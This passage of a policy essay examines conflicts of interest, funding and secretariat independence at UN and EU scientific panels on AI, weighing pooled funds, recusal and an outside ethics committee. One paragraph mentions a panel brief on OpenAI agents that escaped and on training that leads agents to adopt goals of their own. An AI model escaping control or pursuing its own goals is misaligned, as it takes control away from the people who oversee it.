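Tucker, Dignum and colleagues published their criticism on 8 July 2026, a week after the panel's first report. They objected that the panel had named its donors without giving the amounts, the conditions or the split between cash and in-kind support. They also asked why the report put frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of harm from existing systems, an emphasis that matches the research interests of some prominent members. They said that none of this was evidence of capture and that they did not doubt those members' integrity.

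The critics' complaint about money is hard to dispute, because a reader can't tell whether a donor paid for one flight or most of the staff. Their suspicion about government influence is weaker. They called it unclear whether states could filter the findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but the panel says its findings need no UN review or approval. The concern about research interests is the hardest to settle. A declaration form wouldn't solve it, because a scientist who has spent years studying a danger will tend to think it important. An explanation of how the panel chose its topics would help more.

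The critics had connections of their own and disclosed each in one sentence under the article. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, had received money from the Omidyar Network.

On 25 September, Byline Times published Ahmed's investigation of ties between the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The panel had published its brief on OpenAI's escaped agents only four days earlier. In announcing the brief, it said that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. That criticism doesn't prove that the brief's authors were independent, because donors can also benefit from alarm, for instance if they fund campaigns for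 stricter rules. Published declarations of interest would at least let readers check which members had such ties and which chapters they worked on.

### Would the remedies work?

**Pooled funds.** Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common or ring-fenced fund, so that no government's contribution is tied to a particular piece of work. This would reduce donors' influence but would not secure the money. The IPCC's trust fund is pooled, yet it is shrinking. The UN climate convention (UNFCCC) has a better model, in which countries share the core budget by an agreed scale. That budget, 74.1 million euros for 2024 and 2025, was fully funded, according to the convention's secretariat. The convention's separate project fund, which depends on voluntary contributions, received only 60 per cent of what it needed, and some projects got nothing. The agreed scale probably matters more than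 the pooling.

The AI groups could copy this on a small scale. If 30 governments each promised 100,000 euros a year for four years, they would cover almost the whole budget, and if one withdrew, the groups would lose funding for little more than half a post. Foundations could help pay for travel for members from poorer countries, provided that they publish the amount and have no investments in AI developers.

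**Recusal.** An expert with a conflict can withdraw from a single decision. This works when the decision concerns one company, such as whether a developer has supported its claims about a model, but it works badly for general rules, because a reporting duty for frontier models affects every leading developer. Small groups would also run short of specialists. If a frontier safety group had three experts on biological weapons and two had recently advised the same developer, the third would decide alone. The EU keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants to replace members who leave. An AI group could also use such a list to replace experts who withdraw from a single decision.

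A stricter rule would bar anyone with industry money from joining. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, a submission from the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, argues that the Commission cannot "actively manage" conflicts on the EU panel because AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics. It also warns that companies could overturn decisions in court if the experts were not objectively impartial. That legal risk is a good reason to bar current employees and consultants, but barring everyone whose university has taken a company's money would leave too few people. The *2021 AI Index Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) found that 65 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America were already going into industry in 2019.

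An expert group needs someone to read members' declarations of interest and decide who sits out, and a standing ethics committee could do this. The UN resolution doesn't assign this task to anyone, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must write and administer its rules. They would have to judge their colleagues and each other. The EU panel's secretariat identifies conflicts, but the AI Office, which uses the panel's advice, runs the secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre.

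A committee of five outsiders could do the job for all three AI groups. National science academies might nominate them, since the academies already have a policy for their own study panels, the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*. The policy warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report even when the panel is competent. Paying each member for ten days a year at the Commission's day rate would cost 19,250 euros in total, well under 1 per cent of the budget. The committee should publish each recusal with a short reason, and its decisions should bind the chairs.

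The UN's digital office coordinates the panel's secretariat, with staff from the UN's telecommunications and education agencies. The office also promotes its own policies, so Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the secretariat and that policy work. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments also did not want the office to serve as the secretariat, partly because UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and they tried to spread the work across the UN. The panel says its secretariat does not direct the science, but staff who also provide "substantive support" can influence a text by preparing the first summary of the evidence.

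The three groups could employ their nine staff under a host with no AI policy of its own, as the IPCC does with the World Meteorological Organization. These staff would usually hear later than staff in a policy office that a drafting committee had changed its timetable or needed a definition at short notice. To reduce that delay, one of the nine would work alongside the drafting bodies and pass on their questions, but would have no part in writing the answers.
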